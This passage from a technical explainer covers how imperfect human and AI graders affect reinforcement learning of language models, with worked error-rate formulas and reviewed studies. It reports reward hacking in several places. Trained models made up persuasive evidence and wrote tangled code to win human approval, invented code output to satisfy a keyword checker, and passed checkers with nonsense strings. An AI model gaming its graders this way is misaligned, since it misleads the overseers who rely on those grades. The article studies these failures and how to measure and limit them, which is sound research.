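Other experiments with simulated errors give the theory mixed support. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of imperfect automatic checkers. In one of them, *The Climb Carves Wisdom* (2025), researchers reversed the rewards for a random share of the questions. With 40% reversed (J = 0.2), Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed (J = 0.4), where the theory predicts slow progress at worst.

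*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether extra computing power makes up for grading errors. It trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics, with simulated errors that accepted wrong answers or rejected right ones, and varied how many answers the models generated for each question. The gap in accuracy persisted even with much more computing power.

A lasting gap could be explained by a penalty that developers often add to training to keep a model close to its starting point, which helps to preserve its other abilities. Training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and with a weaker reward that happens closer to the starting point. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with such a penalty, random errors in the reward both slow training and lower the final accuracy. In their simulations, Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.3% on school mathematics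 with error-free rewards, 69.4% with a J of 0.7, 62.2% with a J of 0.3 and 48.4% with a J of 0.1.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Graders' mistakes are rarely random. Suppose one in ten wrong answers repeats a misconception common in the profession, and the discriminating expert catches none of these but 83% of the rest. The overall catch rate is still 75% and J is still 0.55. But an answer that repeats the misconception always earns the reward, while a right answer earns it only 80% of the time, so the model can earn more by repeating the misconception.

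Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and patterned errors by training two models on arithmetic, again with a simulated checker. Random errors mostly slowed learning, and so did consistently rejecting correct answers written in a certain format. Even when the checker rejected every answer in English, one of the models was only delayed, because it learned to answer in Chinese.

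Consistently accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the checker accepted anything that contained the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for an error-free checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model began to write code and make up the code's output instead of doing the calculation. "Certainly", by contrast, fits easily into a correct solution.

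In another test, the checker accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right number. Egashira and colleagues then halved this range so that only overestimates, or only underestimates, could pass. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers, so it had a higher J at the start, but training with it produced a worse model. The one-sided range seems to have pushed the model steadily in one direction.

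Grading with a perfect checker at one step in ten mostly rescued the runs that had levelled off, but the "python" run needed it at every second step. A developer might similarly use a small number of carefully checked expert grades to limit the harm from cheaper ones, though these experiments didn't test that with people.

Zhu and Kang's *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) provides the closest evidence on human mistakes. They took 600 questions about databases, each with a reference answer written by a person, and found errors in 372 of them. They corrected the errors and trained five large models on both the original and corrected versions. The models trained on the original version were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate.

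These mistakes were in an answer key, not in graders' verdicts. But a wrong key works like a grader with a fixed misconception, because the checker always rejects the right answer and accepts a particular wrong one.

In a second experiment, Zhu and Kang built a mathematics set in which every reference answer was wrong. They used wrong answers that the model had produced before training, so it could easily produce them again and collect the reward. The model trained on this set scored 9 points lower on a standard test than one trained on correct answers, and did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Earlier researchers had reported little harm from training on answers that were supposedly all wrong, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of those answers were right.

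### Reward models that separate answers too little

Developers who can't afford a human verdict on every answer train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the verdicts. Suppose a reward model perfectly predicted each grader's average acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. Trained on the layperson's verdicts, it would give right answers 0.80 and wrong ones 0.50. Trained on the discriminating expert's verdicts, it would also give right answers 0.80, but wrong ones only 0.25.

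Both reward models would rank every right answer above every wrong one, but the gap would be 0.30 for the one trained on the layperson's verdicts and 0.55 for the one trained on the expert's. The variance of their rewards across a model's answers would be J² × P(1 − P), where J is the gap and P is the share of answers that are right. With half the answers right, the variance would be 0.023 for the layperson's reward model and 0.076 for the expert's.

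In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that low variance of this kind makes training slow, however accurately the reward model ranks answers. Their experiment used an existing reward model in place of human graders. They made a copy of it that ranked answers identically but gave them more similar rewards. A small language model improved more slowly when trained with this copy than with reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of its answers correctly.

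After one pass through the training data, improvement on the stand-in for human judgement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with ranking accuracy. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of them built to have perfect accuracy and low variance, so they don't mean that accuracy is generally harmful. Razin and colleagues also found that the advantage of the less accurate models could disappear with longer training, because the language model learned to exploit their mistakes.

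Reward variance helps only if it comes from real differences between answers. A grader who decides by tossing a coin gives rewards with a variance of 0.25, the highest possible for rewards of 0 and 1, but has a J of 0.

In the idealised example, dividing each question's rewards by their standard deviation would make the two reward models equally useful. But a real reward model makes prediction errors, and the division would enlarge those too. When the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers is smaller, the developer needs more verdicts to keep the errors small relative to the gap.

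### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows a grader's two error rates, there is a simple way to restore the average reward. Natarajan and colleagues published the general method in 2013 for learning from examples with wrong labels, and El Mansouri and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning:

corrected reward = [reward − (1 − catch rate)] ÷ J.

| Grader | Corrected reward for acceptance | Corrected reward for rejection |
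|---|---|---|
| Layperson | +1.67 | −1.67 |
| Sceptic | +2.34 | −0.78 |
| Discriminating expert | +1.36 | −0.45 |

With these values, right answers earn an average of 1 and wrong answers an average of 0, whoever grades them. The sceptic rejects so many right answers that a rejection is weak evidence of an error. It therefore carries a smaller penalty than a rejection by the layperson, while an acceptance by the sceptic earns a larger reward.

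Correcting rewards with each grader's own error rates is most useful when graders with different thresholds share the work. If sceptical graders happen to get the long answers and lenient graders the short ones, uncorrected rewards will train the model to write short answers. The correction removes that bias.

Dividing by J corrects the average reward, but it also multiplies the random variation in the rewards by 3.3 for the layperson, 3.1 for the sceptic and 1.8 for the expert. The developer therefore needs more grades to estimate the average precisely. *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) reports a related problem in ordinary classification. In a simulation with 40% of one class and 30% of the other mislabelled, a version tuned for accuracy beat the unbiased correction.

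Correcting for a misplaced threshold therefore adds less random variation than correcting for poor discrimination. If the expert becomes very sceptical, with a c of −1, and rejects 96% of wrong answers and 59% of right ones, J falls to 0.37 and the correction enlarges the random variation by a factor of 2.7. That is still less than the factor of 3.1 for a layperson with the best possible threshold.

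If graders gave ratings, the developer can choose a new cutoff without asking anyone to grade again. In the earlier example of a grader with a four-point scale, J is 0.40 if only "certainly wrong" counts as a rejection and 0.50 if "probably wrong" does too. But no cutoff can raise the layperson's J above 0.33. Raising it further would take better information, more training or several independent opinions on each answer.

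### How well the correction works

The developer first has to measure the grader's error rates on answers with known labels, and the number of answers needed grows with 1/J². To be 95% sure of estimating J to within 20%, the developer needs about 2,400 right answers and 2,400 wrong ones for the layperson, and about 720 of each for the expert, according to a conservative formula from El Mansouri and colleagues.

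The correction also needs a change to work with GRPO. GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any constant already subtracted from the rewards or used to divide them. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have.

In tests with real AI reward models as graders, the correction without division by the standard deviation raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points on school mathematics and by 0.1 to 1.5 points on programming.

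However, some of these differences may be chance. One version of the correction for GRPO kept the usual division, so by the researchers' algebra it should have matched uncorrected training. But with one reward model it scored 72.8%, compared with 76.5% for uncorrected training. Gains of two or three points are hard to interpret when two methods that should be equivalent differ by almost four.

The same experiments show that a measured J can be a poor guide to how well a reward model works in training. One reward model caught 98% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of right ones, for a J of 0.59. Another had rates of 78% and 32%, for a J of 0.46. Yet without correction, the reward model with the higher J produced the less accurate model in all three comparisons. El Mansouri and colleagues measured the error rates on answers they had made wrong by changing numbers. A reward model may be much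 worse at catching the mistakes a language model makes by itself. A developer who tests graders on planted errors could be misled in the same way.

Cai, Wang and colleagues developed a method that needs only the false rejection rate (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, 2025). A small AI model estimates that rate during training by rechecking some of the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that, with real automatic checkers, this improved results by 1.2 to 2.8 points. For human grades, an expert could recheck a sample of the answers that laypeople rejected.

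But the method failed on errors that followed a pattern. On mathematics problems with half of the reference answers wrong, it did no better than ordinary GRPO, even when Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates. On the database questions with real human errors, models trained with it were still 5.1% to 16.3% less accurate than those trained on the corrected questions. The developer can't tell from an average error rate which questions have wrong reference answers, so has to find those questions and correct them.

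## Comparisons, filters and repeated selection

Besides rewarding a model for each accepted answer, developers ask graders to choose the better of two answers, discard the answers that graders reject, or generate many answers and keep the best. A grader's threshold usually has no effect on a comparison, but it largely determines which answers a filter keeps. Discrimination matters in every case, and it can fall when developers train a model against the grader.

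### Choosing the better of two answers

A grader who has to pick the better of two answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, doesn't need a cutoff. A sceptic who marks both answers down by the same amount still ranks them in the same order. The chance of choosing the right answer is the AUC, which equals Φ(d′/√2) for bell curves of equal width. It is 72% for the layperson, 73% for the sceptic and 86% for the discriminating expert. The layperson and the sceptic differ by 25 points in catch rate but by only about 1 point here. Comparisons are therefore a simple way to test whether experts discriminate better than laypeople.

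The threshold cancels only if it applies equally to both answers. If a cue such as a citation or a confident tone makes an answer look better by k, the formula becomes Φ((d′ − k)/√2) when the wrong answer has the cue and Φ((d′ + k)/√2) when the right one does. With k = 0.5, the layperson chooses correctly 60% of the time in the first case and 83% in the second. If the cue appears equally often on right and wrong answers, these effects on accuracy nearly cancel. But graders still prefer answers with the cue when both answers are right or both are wrong, so the model learns to add it.

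Allowing ties brings back a kind of threshold. If the layperson answers "about the same" whenever the two impressions differ by less than one standard deviation, they call a tie on 45% of pairs and are correct on 83% of the rest. That is close to the expert's 86%, although the layperson's discrimination hasn't changed. As with "unsure" verdicts, researchers should either make every grader choose or report the ties separately.

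Severity also matters if different people score the two answers. Suppose the sceptic marks every answer 0.67 standard deviations lower than the layperson, which is the gap between their thresholds. If the sceptic scores the right answer and the layperson the wrong one, the right answer gets the higher score only 55% of the time. If they swap, it does so 86% of the time. The developer can avoid this by having one person score both answers, or by subtracting each grader's average score before comparing. Subtracting averages works if graders receive their answers at random.

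Some developers build pairs from accept-or-reject verdicts by matching an accepted answer with a rejected one. Among pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the share the grader orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly equals J, the catch rate minus the false rejection rate. An extreme threshold therefore weakens this signal, just as it weakens a direct reward.

A developer also can't learn from a comparison that both answers are wrong. If a model is right 5% of the time, about 90% of its pairs contain two wrong answers. Graders who must choose will pick the more convincing wrong answer, and the model will learn from that choice. An accept-or-reject grader can at least reject both.

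### Keeping only accepted answers

Developers often have a model write many answers, keep the ones that graders accept, and train the next model on those. The odds that a kept answer is right are

odds after filtering = odds before × (1 − false rejection rate) ÷ (1 − catch rate).

The last part of the formula is the share of right answers that pass divided by the share of wrong answers that pass. This ratio is 1.6 for the layperson, 2.3 for the sceptic and 3.2 for the discriminating expert. The table applies it to three models and gives the share of answers kept when half are right.

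| Grader | Right after filtering, from 5% | From 50% | From 95% | Answers kept, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 8% | 62% | 97% | 65% |
| Sceptic | 11% | 70% | 98% | 41% |
| Discriminating expert | 14% | 76% | 98% | 53% |

The sceptic does better than the layperson as a filter, though not in a comparison, because a stricter grader keeps fewer answers but a larger share of them are right. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. When half its answers are right, the sceptic's filter raises the share of right answers by 8 points more than the layperson's. When 95% are right, the extra gain is about 1 point, and the sceptic keeps only 55% of the answers, compared with the layperson's 79%.

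If new answers cost almost nothing, strict laypeople can replace experts. A layperson who rejected 65% of the right answers would match the expert's 76% purity but keep only 23% of all answers. The developer would need 2.3 times as many grades to get the same amount of data, so laypeople would be the better choice if each of their grades cost less than about 43% of the price of an expert's.

### What a strict grader throws away

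This calculation makes strict graders look better than they are, because it assumes that every rejected right answer can be replaced by another. If a grader's doubts are concentrated on one subject, a strict threshold can remove nearly all the right answers on that subject.

Developers have a reason to make AI judges stricter. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that accepting wrong answers made up at least 70% of the judges' errors in 14 of the 20 set-ups it reviewed. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested the effect of a stricter standard for accepting answers. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. They used the verdicts as rewards rather than as a filter, but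 a strict filter would remove the same answers.

One judge accepted an answer only if it gave the answer a probability above 0.98 of being correct. It gave "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic 0.96 and rejected it. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states that Llama answered correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, on questions it had not trained on, Llama said "I don't know" for 98% of the capitals of former states it had known, but it still named the capitals of present-day states. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama got 94% of the refused capitals right.

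Strictness alone doesn't explain this. With four strict judges, Llama refused 89–98% of questions about former capitals it had known, compared with 50% under random rejections that made it say "I don't know" equally often overall. Yue and Vance also copied one judge's verdicts at a more moderate threshold and changed only the 12 on former capitals. Llama refused 5% of questions about unseen former capitals when all 12 verdicts were acceptances, and 90% when all were rejections. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges shared the doubt about former capitals.

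Human experts could do the same if they distrust a whole class of answers, such as those that depart from their profession's customs. An average false rejection rate would hide this, so a developer who uses strict graders should also calculate the rate for each subject.

The same experiments suggest a limit to what a grader's knowledge can add. Even when the reward came from the answer key, or from a judge that knew the answers, only about one in a hundred answers to new questions were corrected because of that knowledge. These were short training runs on isolated facts, where learning one answer helps little with the next.

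### Sampling until an answer passes

A developer can also have a model write answers until the grader accepts one, and show the user only that answer. The accepted answers are right as often as with a filter, and the average number of attempts is 1 divided by the share of answers the grader accepts. If half the model's answers are right, that is 1.5 attempts with the layperson, 1.9 with the expert and 2.4 with the sceptic.

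Alternatively, the model writes a fixed number of answers and the developer takes the one with the highest score. This needs no threshold. For two answers, if P is the chance that one answer is right,

share right = P² + 2P(1 − P) × AUC.

If half the answers are right, letting the grader choose between two raises accuracy from 50% to 61% for the layperson or the sceptic and to 68% for the expert. With more answers to choose from, the AUC is no longer enough to predict accuracy. The winner comes from the few best-looking answers, so accuracy depends on how many of those are convincing errors.

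The table compares two invented graders with the same AUC of 0.83. For the first, right and wrong answers form bell curves of equal width. For the second, the curve for wrong answers is 1.25 times as wide as the curve for right ones, as in the earlier example with a four-point scale. Half the answers are right, and both graders become stricter with each row.

| Right answers that pass | Share right, equal widths | Share right, more varied errors |
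|---|---|---|
| 93% | 62% | 65% |
| 84% | 69% | 71% |
| 50% | 84% | 81% |
| 16% | 94% | 87% |
| 2% | 98% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 89% |

The second grader is better at lenient thresholds and worse at strict ones. Raising its threshold past a certain point increases the share of accepted answers that are wrong, because too many of the answers it scores highest are convincing errors. Testing the two graders only at lenient thresholds would therefore favour the second, even though the first is better for strict selection.

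Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove this in general in *ROC-n-reroll*. For a given question, the results of both methods depend only on the model's initial accuracy and the grader's ROC curve. As the number of attempts grows, the relevant part of the curve shifts from the end where the grader accepts almost everything to the end where it rejects almost everything. These ends can have quite different shapes, so early results are compatible with anything from no further progress to perfect accuracy. Both methods approach the same limit, but sampling until acceptance needs fewer attempts to reach a given accuracy below it, as long as the curve is concave.

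Their experiments with AI judges are consistent with this. On school mathematics, judges with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy when the model made few attempts, but different accuracy when it made more. *SWE-RM* (2025) describes the opposite case, in which two automatic checkers of software did about equally well at picking the best of many attempts but differed by 0.095 in AUC. If a developer used these checkers to reward every attempt, their performance along the whole ROC curve would matter, not just at the strict end, where they accept few attempts.

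Some graders, such as a fixed set of tests, have no stricter setting. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied language models that write programs until one passes a set of tests. The researchers then ran a much longer set of tests to find the wrong programs that had passed. More attempts can't make a passing program more likely to be right, so for many weaker models even unlimited attempts wouldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

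More attempts can also make results worse. Suppose the tests pass every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones. On a task that the model solves 90% of the time, more than 99% of the passing programs are correct. On a task it solves 1% of the time, only 17% are. A long run of failures suggests that the task is hard, so a program that passes on the fiftieth attempt is more likely to be wrong than one that passes on the first. When Stroebl and colleagues counted a wrong program as a loss, the best number of attempts was often below ten. When the loss was larger than the gain from a correct program, the best number for some weak models was zero.

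### When the model learns what passes

Developers can filter repeatedly, training a model on the accepted answers and then filtering its new answers. If the rates stayed constant and each model reproduced the mix it had trained on, every round would multiply the odds of a right answer by the same factor. Three rounds would raise the share of right answers from 50% to 80% with the layperson, 92% with the sceptic and 97% with the expert.

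The rates stay constant only if graders' mistakes are random. A grader who accepts a wrong answer in the first round because it is convincing will probably accept it again in the second. Dorner and colleagues prove a related result for training with rewards, where the model is penalised for moving away from its starting point. If the grader always gives the same answer the same verdict, the trained model's answers approach the mix that one round of filtering would produce as the penalty shrinks to zero. With the layperson as grader, 62% of the answers in that mix would be right, however long training lasted.

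Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration with human graders in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model with rewards based on people's judgements or a stand-in for them. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. Its reward came from a reward model trained either on judgements of similar arguments ("task-specific") or on general preferences between chatbot answers. Another model wrote programs and earned a reward for passing the two easiest tests, which resembled the tests people write to check a program.

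Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each story answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. They approved the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often than the same models' work before training, although it was hardly more accurate. The trained story model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled programs that passed all the graders' own tests but failed others.

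Wen and colleagues report how often graders accepted wrong answers and how often they were mistaken overall, but not how often they rejected right answers. We can estimate that rate from the models' accuracy, which was about 50% on the stories and 35% on the programs.

| Task and reward | Stage | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected (estimate) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific | Before | 59% | 45% | 0.4 | 0.0 |
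| | After | 35% | 52% | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Stories, general | Before | 53% | 35% | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| | After | 30% | 26% | 0.1 | +0.6 |
| Programs | Before | 70% | 34% | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| | After | 52% | 42% | 0.3 | +0.1 |

In all three cases, the graders became less able to tell right answers from wrong ones, which greater leniency alone would not cause. The values are rough. Wen and colleagues measured the acceptance of wrong answers only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, and the estimates imply that approval rose by 16 points with the general reward, when it actually rose by 9.4. The fall in discrimination on the stories is more certain, because when half the answers are right, J is 1 minus twice the overall error rate, whatever the two separate rates are. J fell from about 0.18 to 0.04 with the general reward, and from 0.14 to −0.17 with the task-specific one.

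It is less clear whether ordinary training has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious flaws in that paper's set-up. The code cut the stories so short that the model lacked the information to answer about 86–88% of the questions, and the reward models never saw the stories. Without the stories, a reward model can hardly reward accuracy, though it can still reward persuasion. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the stories and used a newer model, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

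They found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the tests on people. The original results still show that people can become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when a model learns to please a poorly informed grader, but not how much worse they become when the grader has the facts.

### Later tests with AI judges

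Similar experiments with AI judges do supply both error rates. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had the language model Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers and train on those verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou then had other models not involved in the training judge the same answers. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

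| Judge | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (itself) | 35% → 9% | 4% → 4% | 1.41 → 0.50 | +1.09 → +1.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | 43% → 23% | 5% → 7% | 1.43 → 0.76 | +0.89 → +1.10 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 24% → 8% | 3% → 3% | 1.18 → 0.47 | +1.31 → +1.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% → 43% | 25% → 35% | 0.72 → 0.21 | +0.31 → +0.28 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama must all accept | 56% → 45% | 25% → 36% | 0.83 → 0.22 | +0.26 → +0.24 |

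Every judge lost about half or more of its discrimination. Qwen3-4B rejected the same share of right answers as before, so its cutoff hadn't moved. Its c rose, which makes it seem more lenient, but only because the wrong answers now looked more like right ones.

Requiring all three judges to accept an answer made the panel much stricter than Qwen3-4B alone, but this gave little protection against wrong answers. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward in training, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%, and the panel's verdicts then barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

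Changing the procedure worked much better. Qwen3-4B accepted 72% of the wrong answers when Zhou told it to recompute the solution, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. The judge could solve 93% of the problems, whereas the model being trained had to answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. The method needs a grader who can solve the problem, and it made a weak judge of computer programs perform worse. The result gives experts who can solve the problem a reason to try writing their own answer first.

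Judges that separate right from wrong answers well at the start seem to hold up better during training, though they still get worse. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models against several AI judges and set each judge's threshold so that 80% of right answers passed at the start. With the smaller model, the best judge (AUC 0.89) rejected 84% of wrong answers at first and 53% later. The weakest (AUC 0.74) fell from 55% to 1%. Across 12 combinations of judge and model, a higher initial AUC was associated with less deception (rank correlation −0.69).

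But the initial measurements didn't determine the later results. Three judges with AUCs of 0.83 to 0.84 all caught 72–74% of the smaller model's errors at first. Late in training, they caught 24%, 14% and 11%. No one has run the equivalent experiment on human experts and laypeople, and Wen and colleagues note that they didn't compare graders of different ability.

### Measuring the grader again

Developers therefore need to measure both quantities again on the trained model's answers. Suppose the discriminating expert's catch rate falls from 75% to 40%, while the false rejection rate stays at 20%. Then d′ falls from 1.52 to 0.59 and J from 0.55 to 0.20. If a developer still corrected the rewards with the old rates, wrong answers would receive an average reward of 0.64 instead of the intended 0.

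A grader's error rates can change even if no one trains a model against it. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of wrong answers caught by one automatic checker fell from 68% to 17% as the models that wrote the answers became stronger. The same checker rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter. A developer who moves to harder questions could therefore see both rates worsen.

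A grader's catch rate also depends on the mix of errors. A grader who catches 90% of crude errors and 30% of subtle ones catches 60% overall when the two are equally common. If the model stops making crude errors, the rate falls to 30%, although the grader has not changed and the model has improved. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) shows that such a change can even reverse which of two checkers has the higher AUC. Researchers should therefore report the catch rate for each kind of error.

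Old answers can't replace new ones in these tests. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), an AI checker did well on a fixed set of mathematics answers, but the model being trained learned to pass the checker by writing a single bracket or a long string of nonsense. Those answers wouldn't fool a person, but a fixed set would be just as unlikely to contain the errors that do.

A developer can take a fresh sample of answers at regular intervals, label it without relying on the same graders, and mix in some answers from before training without telling the graders which are which. If the graders now reject fewer answers, both right and wrong, and d′ is unchanged, new instructions may be enough to restore the old threshold. If d′ has fallen, stricter instructions will mostly make the graders reject more right answers. The graders will instead need better information, more time or help from someone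 who knows the subject better.
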